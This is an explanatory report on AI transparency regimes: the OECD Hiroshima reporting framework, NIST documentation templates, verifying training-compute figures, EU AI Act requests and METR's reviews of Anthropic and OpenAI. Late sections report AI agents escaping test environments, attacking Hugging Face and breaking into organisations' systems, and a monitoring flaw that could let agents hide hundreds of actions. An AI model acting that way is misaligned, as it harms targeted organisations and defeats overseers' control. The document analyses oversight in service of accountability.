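To be eligible, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues also found that the rule excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, where a government-backed institute developed Falcon 180B.

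In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the 20 reports then available for the OECD. They compared what organisations wrote in each of the seven sections and drew out common practices. (The OECD's current page on the framework gives the number of reports analysed as 25.)

Larger technology firms described more advanced methods, particularly for risks to society. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the largest firms used technical tools such as watermarks. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.

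The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that openness about training data varied. Some developers of downloadable models documented their data thoroughly, while others, especially those that sell to businesses, disclosed less.

These findings show what companies are willing to say, but they are weaker evidence of actual practice because the OECD had not checked the answers. Large firms may manage risk better, but they also have more staff to write about it. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance, so binding law may explain some of the good practice described in these voluntary reports.

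### Why the answers are hard to compare

The reports differ most obviously in length, from 9 to 60 pages. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed people from 11 of the companies that had filed, seven Japanese and four American. Many interviewees were unsure what some questions meant, how much detail to give, or whether to write about one model or the whole company.

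Some organisations wrote their reports for governments, and others for business customers, the general public or international bodies. A report that helps an engineer assess a supplier will look different from one meant for shareholders. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation state its intended audience at the start. Many organisations also valued the reporting because it made their own departments talk to one another.

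Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations had described company-wide practices, ten had mixed these with information on particular models, and one had concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. (Their study comes from Brookings, a think tank that receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. One author has since joined Amazon's cloud division.)

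OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to two questions in the same section show the difference in style. In response to a question about how it classifies risks, OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to rate a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model rated "High" for capability needs additional protection.

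Two questions later, organisations were asked how they test whether a model is ready to leave the development stage. Anthropic answered with one sentence referring readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its own website. That section may contain a great deal of information, but a reader comparing the two companies has to find it and work out which parts answer the question, and the page may have changed since April 2025.

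Anthropic's approach is efficient for a company that already publishes a lot. It also fits a pattern that Bogen and colleagues suggest, in which the companies under the most scrutiny may give less detail than smaller ones because they can refer readers to documents they already control.

In their longer answers, organisations rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other figures that would show whether a practice worked, and they often didn't make clear whether a measure was in place or only planned. The form caused some of these gaps. For example, a company asked whether it has a privacy policy can truthfully answer yes without explaining how it removes personal details from its training data.

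### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. It made the form simpler and more structured to attract more small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). It also distinguished between model developers, application developers who build products on models, and deployers who use those products.

The table compares the first questionnaire with the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

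| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 39, mostly answered in free text | 31, many with sub-questions; tick-boxes and free text |
| Who answers what | Same questions for everyone | Each question marked for the roles it suits |
| Severe risks | One general question on how the organisation defines risks | Also asks how it sets thresholds for unreasonable risk |
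| Decision to release | How the organisation tests a system's readiness | Also asks who decides, on what evidence and with what safeguards |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Limits on actions, human oversight, monitoring and logging |
| Training data | Whether the organisation provides information on sources | How it provides that information, with links |
| Training compute | Not requested | Not requested |
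| Checks by the OECD | None | None |

The new questions on thresholds and release decisions are an improvement because they prompt companies to explain their reasoning. A buyer or journalist could compare a good answer with the company's later conduct.

The tick-boxes make it easier to count how many companies report a practice, but not to tell how well they carry it out. For example, a company could truthfully tick the security measures box for "isolated and secure test environments" even if its agents had broken out of one, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Many questions also have a field for naming the tools and metrics an organisation uses, but not for reporting the results.

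The copyright options include useful safeguards, such as respecting robots.txt and avoiding websites known for piracy, but also training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data and preparing data through a "transformative" process. These last two resemble arguments that AI companies make when American copyright holders sue them. A company that selects these two options has stated its legal position but has not necessarily done anything to protect writers.

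The question on training data is mainly for model developers. It has options such as public documentation and reporting to regulators, followed by a request for links. A developer that has completed the EU's training-data summary could link to that. A company can complete the form without giving the size, training compute or energy use of any model.

### Who has filed under version 2.0

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports published since 2 October, already more than in the first round. Ten are from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new form. Eight are from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI have all filed reports. At least 15 of the 25 organisations in the first round have filed again.

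When the new form came out, Japan's ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of them were on the list six months later. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but did not appear, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were still absent. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. No independent analysis of the new reports appears to have been published yet.

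The change of format also makes it harder to see whether a company has improved. Many of the questions have changed within the same seven sections, and a box ticked in 2026 is difficult to compare with two paragraphs written in 2025. The OECD probably had to accept this loss of comparability to attract smaller firms, but it would be a pity to change the format every year.

### What unverified reports are worth

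The best argument for a voluntary code is that it can reach companies that no single country's law covers in the same way. A Japanese telecoms company, an Indian software firm and a Canadian model developer can all fill in the same form. When the OECD (2025) released its analysis, Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that voluntary reporting can spread good practice and reduce differences between national rules. Companies also have an interest in describing their procedures once instead of separately for every government.

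Filing a report can also change how a company works, even if few outsiders read it. A firm that has to write down who can stop a release may discover that nobody has that power. Interviews by Ema and colleagues support this argument, but they spoke only to people whose companies had chosen to take part, and most of these people had drafted the answers.

The reports are much weaker as a way to hold companies to account. An organisation can leave a question blank, give a vague answer or not report at all, and the OECD cannot penalise it. The companies that outsiders might most want to question can therefore stay away. Publicity also puts limited pressure on companies while few people know the reports exist. About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and the researchers had recruited respondents through professional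 networks, where awareness was probably higher than usual.

Participants have also resisted being compared. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in June 2025, some of those present objected strongly that scores would discourage companies from taking part and penalize those that were honest about their weaknesses. The objection is fair for a crude ranking of reports that differ so much in scope. But companies can't expect much credit for openness if nobody may say which of them is more open. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies dislike comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

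The framework could do more without becoming mandatory. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state whether an outsider has audited any part of their report, who did it and what they found. Version 2.0 includes questions about independent testing of AI systems, but none about checks on the report itself. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments and large customers consider good reports when awarding contracts. A health ministry could, for instance, require bidders to file a report and then ask for evidence to support their answers on testing and incidents.

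## NIST's voluntary documentation frameworks

NIST's newest draft is a template for describing a single model or dataset, whereas companies that report under the Hiroshima code mostly describe themselves. The draft follows two NIST documents on managing risk, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 and the Generative AI Profile of 2024. All three are voluntary, but some state laws already refer to the two older ones.

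### Documentation in the AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework lists 72 outcomes under four functions. Each outcome is a short statement of what a well-run organisation has achieved, and many involve writing something down.

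| Function | Purpose | What the organisation should document or communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities | An inventory of its AI systems; its risk policies; the risks and likely impacts of each system |
| Map | Establish what a system is for and where people will use it | Intended purposes and settings; the limits of the system's knowledge; how people will oversee its output |
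| Measure | Test the system | Test sets, metrics and tools; risks it cannot measure; the environmental impact of training |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks | Risks that remain for buyers and users; errors and incidents |

A hospital that wants software to rank emergency patients by urgency might start under Govern by making someone responsible for it. Under Map, it would record that doctors make the final decision and that the supplier never tested the software on children. Under Measure, it would record error rates for different age groups. It might then decide under Manage to use the software only for adults and record the remaining risk to them.

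These records would greatly help an investigation, but the patients may never see them. Under the framework, organisations should tell affected communities about incidents and communicate more broadly about impacts, but it doesn't specify who should see most other records. It also sets no format, so two hospitals could both follow it and produce records that nobody can compare. None of the framework's outcomes mentions training compute.

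### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published on 26 July 2024, covers 12 risks, including false output, leaks of personal data and help with making weapons. It suggests about 200 actions and links each one to an outcome in the framework. Organisations choose the actions that suit them.

Several of the profile's suggested actions cover the same facts as the EU's technical file. A developer should document a model's architecture, training algorithms, data collection, fine-tuning and evaluation data, assumptions and limitations. It should have a policy for recording the origin and history of its training data, "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". A company that builds on someone else's model should list that model and its version in its inventory and document any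 adaptations. The profile also suggests measuring or estimating the energy and water consumed by training and use.

Most of this involves keeping records rather than publishing them. The profile treats incident disclosure as one of its main themes, but NIST noted in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting incidents. The EU and California have since created some.

As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published its revision of the framework or announced a revision of the profile. The White House has instructed NIST to remove references to climate change, which leaves some doubt about whether it will keep the outcome on environmental impact, the only one that bears directly on the energy used in training. NIST could keep it, since companies can measure electricity use without referring to climate change.

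### How the 2026 draft works

The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1) covers publicly available documentation for datasets and models of every kind, including models the public cannot use. It defines a model narrowly as the architecture and parameters, so a filter that blocks dangerous answers is outside its scope even if the developer always supplies it with the model.

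Much of the draft is advice on producing good documents. It recommends that developers start writing early, divide the work among the people who know the details, and ask readers what they need. It also advises them to weigh informativeness against what it calls judiciousness, which means leaving out private, proprietary or irrelevant material. It likewise says that documents "should" be accurate.

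Amironesei and Dunietz use the vocabulary of international standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a document must meet before its publisher can claim that it conforms. "Should" marks a recommendation, which is not necessary for conformance. "May" marks something the standard permits. The fields of a template are correspondingly required, recommended or optional. A field can also be conditionally required, as when a developer must give a retirement date only if it has planned one.

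The base template for models has eight main sections, called root fields. The draft also includes a default profile, which divides these fields into subfields and calls for more information.

| Root field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
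| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

In the default profile, a recommended root field is only one that the developer should put something in. Under training, for example, the subfield for datasets is recommended, while the one for methods and settings is optional. Evaluation metrics and results are recommended, but third-party tests are optional.

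Neither the base template nor the default profile has a field for training compute, hardware or energy, although NIST had suggested in 2024, two years before it drafted the public template, that developers measure the energy used in training. A developer could still publish its FLOP figure in a root field of its own or, arguably, under training methods. But the template has no prompt for the figure, and leaving it out is not a departure from the standard.

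Datasets have a separate template with seven root fields. Its default profile requires some account of what a dataset contains and how the developer built it, and recommends naming the sources. It also requires a description of any personal information the developer knows it contains. However, a company documenting a model may relax these requirements for datasets whose details it does not have or cannot reveal. A developer that keeps its sources secret for commercial reasons could probably rely on that exception.

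The default profile for datasets requires a risk analysis if people have publicly traced negative impacts to the dataset or to similar ones, but the default profile for models only recommends one in the same situation. The draft doesn't explain the difference, which is odd because people usually encounter the model rather than the dataset.

### A very short document that conforms

Suppose the company from the section on counting compute calls its 200-billion-parameter model Heron. Under the base template, the company could publish this and correctly claim that it conforms:

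> Heron, version 2.1, released 2 November 2026.

The required field has to contain enough information to identify the model, and this does. The default profile also requires a short description and a version number for the document itself. Because customers use Heron under a licence, the company must include the terms or a link to them. If it has no retirement date planned and demands no attribution, this would do:

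> Heron 2.1 is a large language model that takes in and produces text. Licence terms: see link. Document version 1.

The second document contains nothing about Heron's size, data, test results or known dangers. The company could also fill in an entry on training with the sentence "We trained Heron on text from several sources." The EU's documentation form covers far more, including compute and energy, but the answers go to regulators rather than the public.

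A buyer would learn almost nothing from the claim that a document "conforms to the NIST template" without seeing the document itself, because the template requires so little. Few serious developers would publish only the required minimum, however. A company that followed every recommendation in the default profile would produce a useful document, and readers who knew the profile could see which recommended fields a company had skipped. NIST also has a good reason to require little, since a demanding voluntary standard may attract nobody.

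### What a profile for one country could add

Anyone may write a profile, including a government, a hospital association or a group of developers. The draft mentions profiles for places with their own policy requirements. A profile can add fields and make optional fields recommended or required, but it can't weaken the base template.

Kenya's government, for instance, could write a profile for general-purpose models offered in the country. The third column shows what the company would then publish about Heron.

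| Field | Default profile | Hypothetical Kenyan profile |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No field | Required: 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with the method of estimation |
| Hardware | No field | Required: 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days |
| Training energy | No field | Required: 8,400 megawatt-hours, including cooling |
| Tests in Swahili | No specific field | Required: results on a named test |
| Overlap between training and test data | No specific field | Required: share of test questions found in the training data |
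| Risk analysis | Recommended if people have traced harm to this model or similar ones | Required: known risks, and those that remain after safeguards |

If the government's profile required the training field but not its compute subfield, the company could comply with the sentence about text from several sources. To get the FLOP figure, the government would have to require the compute subfield, and the draft's rules would then oblige it to require the training field too. It could limit the duty to models above 10^25 FLOP, but readers who found no figure would not know whether the model was below the threshold or the company had ignored the profile. Requiring the figure for every model would avoid that problem.

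This would give the public more information than the EU does, since the AI Act keeps compute figures confidential. But a company in California would not have to follow the profile. Kenya would still need a law, a purchasing rule or a market attractive enough to persuade the company to comply.

The same freedom lets an industry group write a profile that adds very little to the base template. Anyone claiming conformity must therefore specify whether they mean the base template or a particular profile.

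### What changed after the first outline

NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) also had no field for training compute, hardware or energy. It recommended that developers fill in all eight fields, whereas the base template now recommends or requires only two of them. The outline also gave the Hiroshima code as an example of a code of conduct that developers could cite, along with any report they had filed under it. The 2026 draft still has a subfield for codes of conduct but no longer names the Hiroshima code.

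Business groups had asked for more flexibility. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, recommended less prescriptive language and the removal of three items: types of algorithm, the number of parameters, and hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training, such as how far each step adjusts the parameters). He also warned that describing training data in detail could breach licences and lead to lawsuits. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked for tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information.

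The draft keeps all three items the Chamber wanted to remove, but a developer can omit all of them and still conform. Making them optional seems a reasonable compromise for hyperparameters, which mean little to most readers. It is harder to justify for the number of parameters, which IBM, Meta and many others publish, because outsiders need that number to estimate a model's compute.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, wanted NIST's outline to go further. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT mainly objected to the omission of whole AI systems, although many serious risks come from how their parts interact. CDT also asked NIST to distinguish between pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation data, to give governance more weight and to have developers disclose any overlap between training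 and test data.

NIST moved partway towards CDT's position on two of these points. The default profile recommends a separate entry for each use of a dataset, including the stage of training. Governance is now the only root field that the base template recommends. The draft still has no field for overlap. It also still excludes whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature.

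CDT has the stronger argument here from a user's point of view. A hospital buys a system with filters, instructions and access to patient records, and the hospital may learn little about how safely that system works from a document about the parameters alone. But a standard for systems would take longer to write, and NIST can reasonably start with the part developers already know how to document.

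People who gave NIST feedback through the Partnership on AI stressed plain language and mock templates. NIST asked reviewers what kind of completed examples would help but has not yet supplied any. A sample answer for each field might prevent more empty entries than additional rules would.

### The route to an international standard

NIST calls the document a "zero draft" because it is meant to give a standards committee a head start. NIST said the next revision might be the final one, but none appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the draft still appears to lack a compute field. A later version could use slightly different terminology, since NIST has begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, in titles such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

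The finished text will go first to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international AI standards work. INCITS/AI may then propose it as a project to SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If SC 42 accepts the project, national delegations will negotiate the text, and NIST will be one participant among many.

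ISO standards typically take about three years, so one based on this draft is unlikely before 2029 or 2030. The negotiations will give delegations another chance to propose adding fields such as compute and energy to the default profile, although American companies that oppose disclosing much less sensitive facts would probably resist.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

A law can give NIST's guidance legal effect by rewarding companies that follow it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Texas does not require companies to follow the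 profile, but a company that has done so and kept records is much better able to defend itself when the state's attorney general investigates.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 imposes a duty instead of offering a defence. An organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy that takes account of the latest AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable standard. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 originally included a defence much like Texas's, but lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 before any company could use the defence.

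Because the Texas and Montana laws refer to the latest version of the framework, NIST can change how those laws apply without a vote in either state. If NIST drops an outcome on documentation, a power company in Montana has one fewer outcome to consider. This keeps the laws up to date but also gives a federal agency, and the White House that directs it, some influence over state law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. The law does not name NIST, but an ISO standard based on NIST's draft AI 300-1 could become relevant under this requirement. No law appears to cite the draft itself yet.

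Government purchasing may be a quicker route. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which contractors must implement under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Purchasing rules could likewise make model documentation mandatory. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards from suppliers of large language models. An agency could specify the default profile and require the fields for training and evaluation.

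Private buyers can also turn the recommendations into contractual obligations. A hospital group, for example, could require its supplier to complete every recommended field and update the document within 30 days of a new release, and could withhold payment or end the contract if the supplier failed to do so. According to the draft, certification schemes can also make recommended fields compulsory. Small buyers, however, have less leverage and usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

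Courts may also use NIST's guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's alert about a different NIST draft, suggests that the draft could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. But a judge could decide that following a template with one required field proves very little.

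A false claim of conformity is riskier for a company. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements to customers, even about voluntary standards. The bare document about Heron would probably be safe from such a challenge, because it is accurate and meets the standard it claims to meet.

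## Checking whether a disclosure is true

NIST's draft recommends accurate documents, but NIST does not check them. The OECD does not check the reports it publishes either. The AI Office can legally demand evidence, but it has to know what to ask for. A provider might understate the training compute for a model it has declared, or never declare a large training run. Checking documents helps only with understated figures, because an undeclared run leaves the regulator with no documents to check.

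### Internal consistency

A developer can estimate compute from its hardware or from the model's size and data. The two methods draw on different records, so a regulator can check one against the other. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the results as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is weak evidence of non-compliance.

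Near the legal threshold, this leaves a lot of room for a false figure. The company with the 200-billion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, could report 0.9 × 10^25 and escape the extra duties by misstating only two facts.

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 7.5 trillion |
| Chip-days | 350,000 | 350,000 |
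| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Training energy | 8,400 MWh | 8,400 MWh |
| Compute, by either method | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Both methods now give the same false total, and 30% utilisation is not unusual. The public training-data summary would not reveal the change either, because 7.5 trillion and 10 trillion tokens fall in the same size band.

Erben and colleagues propose a third estimate, based on energy. At one kilowatt per chip, 8,400 megawatt-hours corresponds to 350,000 chip-days. This confirms how long the chips ran, but not how much useful arithmetic they did. The energy figure would therefore help catch a company that hid some of its chips, but not one that understated their utilisation.

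The AI Office could learn more by asking for the records behind the figures. An hourly log of the tokens the cluster processed would not match the reported 7.5 trillion unless the company had altered the log too. Plans made before training are also useful. Erben and colleagues recommend that a company notifying the Commission of a large run supply its cluster's specifications, the utilisation it expects based on small trial runs, and the shortest and longest training times it has planned for. If the trials reached 40% utilisation, the company would have to explain why the full run reached only 30%. But a company that claims to be below the threshold sends no notification, so the Office would have to request these plans.

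### Outside estimates

An outsider can estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores without company records. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this method to spot-check models that providers report as well below the threshold. In theory, the method could also reveal an undeclared training run, since people can test a model's abilities once they can use it.

This method can catch only large discrepancies. Even Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by a factor of three, so they could not distinguish 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. They would be more useful if a company reported 5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that scored like others trained with 3 × 10^25. That sixtyfold gap exceeds even the margin Epoch gives for its speculative estimates. But the company might have an honest explanation, such as distillation from a larger model, so a regulator should ask about the gap before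 considering a penalty.

Regulators can also look for the computers. Erben and colleagues suggest a map of large clusters and their owners, compiled from company announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' records of big sales. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. If all of them worked on one model at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. The map would show which companies could train a model of that size, but not whether they had done so.

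It would also have to include fairly small clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The hypothetical company's 10,000 chips have a tenth of that capacity, but they can supply enough training compute to pass the EU threshold in about 29 days. Satellite images and electricity data could reveal unreported clusters, but Erben and colleagues consider this monitoring intrusive and would reserve it for companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

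### Whistleblowers

An engineer who ran the training cluster would know that utilisation was 40%, even if the technical file lists a different figure. Employees can also reveal things that comparing documents would not, such as a run the company never declared or an instruction to keep a figure below the threshold.

The European Commission has launched a Whistleblower Tool that lets technology workers report illegal conduct confidentially, according to the news agency AP. The Commission also has a separate Compliance Tool for people who use the technology. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, which protects people who report them from retaliation. Erben and colleagues would extend a whistleblower programme of this kind to employees of cloud companies, who may see a customer's training run without having a stake in the model.

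The protection is weaker in the United States, where it matters most, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer fired in San Francisco will probably need to rely on American law. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, but a false compute figure in a confidential European file may be neither.

A tip alone is unlikely to support a fine. The AI Office can use it mainly to decide which log to request and from which month, which matters a great deal because its small staff supervises dozens of companies.

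### Formal requests under Article 91

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request. According to Mondaq, each request must specify the information required, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

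Those fines have the same maximum as fines for breaching the main duties. They apply to providers that ignore a request as well as those that answer falsely. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it stays responsible for what they write.

Vagueness is riskier in a reply to the Commission than in a published document because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If a company wrote in its training-data summary that it "may use" a filter, the Commission could require it under Article 91 to say whether it did. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, so a company that misjudged its utilisation by a few percentage points in good faith is probably safe from a fine, unlike one that deliberately reported 30% when its logs showed 40%.

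### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, after several security incidents that summer. In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)).

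Mondaq describes one set of the requests as concerning safety and security, including outside evaluations, protection of models against physical, human and AI-related threats, and monitoring after release. The other set required companies without detailed training-data summaries to supply them and explain how they complied with EU copyright law.

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, as saying that the powers were first used in the week of the article.

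The number of recipients is less certain. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, but Boursorama reports that the Commission confirmed a total of more than 30 for copyright and safety combined on 1 September. Virkkunen has said that about ten firms received safety questions, so the total could be just over 30 or more than 40.

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system under the AI Office's sole supervision, but it can be fined for a false reply. Mondaq mentions no such choice for model providers and describes the August requests as binding, so a provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it can decline to answer.

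The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not itself establish a breach. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* covers the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published any findings from the August requests or imposed a fine over them.

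The requests may still have had some effect. The AI Accountability Lab's count of training-data summaries roughly doubled after August, although new models or the general threat of fines may explain some of the increase.

### Evaluation under Article 92

If a company's answers are not enough to assess its compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives false answers.

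Officials can evaluate a model to test claims that they could not settle by comparing figures. If a provider reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, officials can send the model several thousand such requests and count the refusals. They cannot learn how much compute training took from the model's answers, so they would need logs or code to check that.

Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. AP reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations, and Mondaq links this power to inspections of the AI systems that the Office alone supervises. The Office does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, so the best evidence of what outside reviewers can learn from private access comes from voluntary arrangements in the United States.

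### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic wrote a full report on the risks of its models in August 2026 and published a redacted version. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and it builds its case from eight claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misaligned behaviour.

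In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that the evaluation group METR read the internal version of that section. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

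Private evidence therefore left the overall verdict unchanged but weakened one of the reasons for it. This matters for later models because good monitoring might keep working as models improve, whereas it becomes less safe to assume that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A member of the public who read only the redacted report could have reached the right conclusion but had too much confidence in the safeguards.

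METR's second review covered the section on AI that automates research and development, and METR had access to the private version of the report and extensive other internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator would want to know that, because companies use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards.

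Close reading can also uncover simple mistakes. In an earlier review of the same kind of argument, in Anthropic's report of February 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer who sees only an inadequate disclosure might therefore reject a true claim.

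### What reviewers may publish

Access helps the public only if reviewers can report what they find. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as of October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms.

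METR's earlier pilot, by contrast, produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that case METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two projects asked different questions, so the contrast does not show that companies in general have become more secretive, but it does show why a reader needs to know how much a company removed.

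In a separate pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

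| Review | What the reviewers saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Anthropic, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |
| Anthropic, research speed | Scores for unreleased models, internal estimates, staff interviews | Redacted most of the most informative evidence; METR described what it could |
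| OpenAI, monitoring of agents | Code, documents and some technical staff | Could redact, and the reviewers could not independently disclose it |

The right to disclose redactions places little burden on a company and makes a review much easier to interpret. Without it, a reader of a short public summary cannot tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, and the public got only a broad summary.

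### How much access an audit needs

Many outside evaluators have only black-box access to a model, meaning they can send it queries and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little, because auditors who have to guess which inputs will cause a failure may miss them. With access to a model's weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for such inputs systematically. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use.

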